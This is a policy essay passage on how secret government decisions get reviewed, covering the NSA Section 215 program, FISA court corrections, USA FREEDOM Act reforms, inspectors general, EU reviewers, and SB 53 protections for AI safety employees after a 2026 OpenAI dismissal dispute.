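Some members of Congress knew about the program. The Justice Department prepared classified explanations for members before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, but in 2011 the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the document on to the rest of the House. Two senators on the Intelligence Committee, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, objected to the program, but because it was classified, they could only warn in public that Americans would be angry to learn how their government interpreted the law. At an open hearing in March 2013, Wyden asked James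 Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir." Wyden had the access and independence a reviewer needs, but he could do very little with them.

In *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015), a federal appeals court unanimously held that Section 215 had never authorized the program. The judges reasoned that the word "relevant" would set no limit if it covered any records that might become useful one day. The government argued that Congress had accepted its reading by renewing the law. The court rejected this because Congress could not have approved an interpretation that many members and the public had never heard of.

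The civil liberties group that brought the case could sue only because the leaked order showed that its telephone company was handing over records. In February 2013, a few months before the leak, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to a related program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them.

The government's reading was arguable. A trial judge upheld it in December 2013, and when the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found in January 2014 that the program lacked a sound legal basis, two of its five members disagreed. But the board found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The secret court could have heard these arguments in 2006, but nobody there had the job of making them, so they were not made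 until after a leak.

The closest parallel in AI is the legal authority for the federal reviews. The June order names no statute, and officials have withheld the only document they identified about legal authority. A careful government lawyer may have found a sound basis, but the surveillance court's judges also thought they had one.

### What the closed system caught

The same court also found and corrected serious violations without help from the public. In January 2009, the Justice Department told it that the NSA had been comparing each day's incoming call records with an alert list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had met the required standard of suspicion. The NSA had described the list inaccurately to the court since 2006. In March, Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this central safeguard had "never functioned effectively" and barred the agency from searching the records without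 the court's approval for each number, except in an emergency. He restored the agency's usual authority in September, after it had overhauled its procedures.

In 2011, the government disclosed that a different program was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Judge John Bates ruled that the NSA's rules for handling them violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The agency changed the rules within two months and later deleted the older material.

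Defenders of closed review can fairly say that the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court were tougher than the public assumed. Critics often point out that the court rejected only 11 of roughly 34,000 surveillance applications between its opening and the end of 2012. Reggie Walton, its presiding judge, told Congress in 2013 that this figure does not count applications that changed under questioning. Over three months that year, about 24% of applications had substantive changes.

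Still, both of the big corrections began with the government admitting a problem. The court had no investigators, and Walton acknowledged that it had to rely on the government's account of its own compliance. Bates complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major program. The public didn't see his ruling until August 2013. When Walton learned in 2009 that the safeguards had failed for almost three years, he corrected how the NSA searched the records but didn't change the underlying legal interpretation. Closed review seems to be fairly good at enforcing known rules against an agency that reports its mistakes, but it did much worse at examining whether the rules were lawful.

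### The repairs of 2015

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection. The executive branch must now review every ruling by the court that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable. If it withholds the ruling for national security reasons, it must publish a summary. The court must also keep a list of at least five outside advocates eligible for clearances. It must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless it finds that inappropriate.

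There is decent evidence that both changes have done some good. In 2018, outside advocates helped persuade Judge James Boasberg that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans were unlawful. The government appealed and lost, the FBI changed its rules, and the decisions became public in October 2019. A 2022 ruling, published in May 2023, described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including some for donors to a congressional campaign. Members of Congress cited such findings when they debated the surveillance law in April 2024. A proposal to require warrants for these searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Legislators argued in public over a known practice and voters could see which side each one took, which is roughly what democratic control would look like in this field.

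The statistics improved as well. Of 1,752 applications in 2016, the court granted 1,378 as submitted, modified 339 (about 19%), denied 26 in part and denied 9 outright. The modification rate suggests that Walton's point was sound.

The weaknesses are mostly in who controls the process. The executive branch does the redacting, and both rulings took about a year to reach the public. The judge decides whether a case needs an advocate. In 2016 and 2017, the court approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, with no advocate present. The applications looked like routine requests about one person, but an inspector general later found they were full of errors that the court had missed.

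### Inspectors general and judges

An inspector general is a watchdog inside a federal agency who can read its files and question its staff. In December 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the Page applications. He then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could produce supporting files for 25 of them, and all 25 appeared to contain errors, though the department later judged nearly all of these errors immaterial. Four judges had approved the Page applications based on what the FBI told them. Horowitz found the problems because he could check the applications against the original evidence.

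He could not punish anyone or change the rules, but he could publish his findings, and the FBI's director ordered more than 40 corrective steps in response. Inspectors general at the Commerce Department or the NSA could likewise check whether officials conducting AI reviews treated comparable models alike and whether the trusted partners met the stated criteria, then publish a redacted report.

The independence of inspectors general is less secure than it was. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. The heads of some national security agencies can also stop an inspector general's inquiry, though they must tell Congress.

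Judges are much harder to remove. In a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, a judge may read the withheld records in private, as the judge in Protect Democracy's case could do with the framework, and can order their release. But the judge decides only whether an exemption covers the document, and an unwise or unfair framework may still be properly classified. The judge would also see only the documents in dispute, which might not show how officials applied the framework to any particular model. The judge could at least say publicly whether the text contains the kind of law that citizens ought to know about, which would help Congress decide what to examine.

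### Reviewers in the European Union

The European Ombudsman comes close to being a good reviewer of secrecy decisions. The European Parliament elects the Ombudsman, so the European Commission has no say in who holds the post. In the dispute over X's risk report, the Commission gave the Ombudsman a copy of the document it was withholding from the public, and the Ombudsman published a verdict against the Commission. X posted its redacted report on November 27, 2024, twelve days after the Ombudsman sent the Commission its first critical findings, though EU law was about to require publication anyway.

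The Commission disagreed, arguing at length that such reports resemble the files in a competition case and that releasing one early would deny the platform its legal right to remove confidential passages first. The second argument is reasonable, but consulting X about redactions, as the Ombudsman had suggested, would also have addressed it. Only a court had the power to decide between the Commission and the Ombudsman. For an AI model report, the Ombudsman could confirm that officials had read the document before refusing to release it, but the office is not equipped to judge whether a passage about a failed biological safeguard would help an attacker.

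The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of experts, up to 60 under the Commission's rules, to advise the AI Office. Members must be independent of AI developers and may not take instructions from anyone. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", and the Commission may then open an evaluation of the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

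These powers are useful for checking companies but much weaker for checking the AI Office, because the Commission selects the panel's members, decides whether to request the documents, and decides what to do about an alert. The act does not expressly let the panel publish an alert that the Commission has ignored. A small amendment would help a good deal: the AI Office could be required to state each year how many alerts it had received and how many had led to an evaluation. Outsiders could then notice if the panel's warnings were not being acted on.

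### Employees and the OpenAI dismissals

Every reviewer discussed so far depends on someone handing over the right files. Employees already know which files matter, but they also have the most to lose of any reviewers, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 illustrates.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October. On October 8 they posted a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI replied publicly the next morning that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

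The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, that Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter warned that the company's messages about the dismissals had made staff afraid to disagree openly.

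Both accounts could be largely true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something the company's rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people whose work is inconvenient. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing what information the researchers shared, whether METR was entitled to it, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who made similar mistakes. OpenAI has not disclosed any of this. Someone could check these facts without making them public, but no outside body has an obvious duty to do so.

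SB 53's employee protections would probably not settle the matter either. They might well cover all three, and an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that there is a qualifying danger or a breach of the act. But they apply only to reports made to certain people, whom AGORA's copy of the act lists:

- the state Attorney General
- a federal authority
- someone with authority over the employee
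- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

METR is not one of these. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for what he told METR, the new protections probably do not apply to that conversation, however serious its subject. They probably don't cover Balesni's exchanges with other companies or anything an employee posts on X either. The letter to the oversight groups can't have been the reason for the dismissals, because it describes them. If any of the three had earlier reported a qualifying danger to a manager, the protections would cover that report.

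The law strongly protects disclosures on the list. Suppose an engineer tells the Attorney General that a developer skipped a risk assessment its published framework promises, and the company dismisses her three weeks later for mishandling documents. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order relief while the case continues, must consider whether the dismissal would frighten her colleagues into silence, and can keep the order in force during an appeal. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees.

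Large developers must also run a channel for anonymous internal reports. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who files a report. They must also share the reports and their responses at least quarterly with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses, which makes it harder for a board to claim that it was not told.

The Legislature could add outside evaluators to the list of protected recipients. An engineer who noticed that a company had given its evaluator a misleading test result could then correct it without first going to the Attorney General, who may not understand the problem. Companies would object that they need to control what information leaves the company, and some might respond by hiring fewer evaluators or giving them less access. The Legislature could meet most of that objection by protecting only disclosures to evaluators the company already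 works with, about the subject of their work. An employee who sent METR the design of an unrelated model would not be protected.

Classified information is harder to report. An engineer who learned from a classified briefing that officials had ignored their own threshold could not lawfully tell California's Attorney General. The usual routes are an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees. If the engineer went to an inspector general, SB 53's phrase "a federal authority" would probably protect them from retaliation by the company, but the act does not say whether a congressional committee counts.
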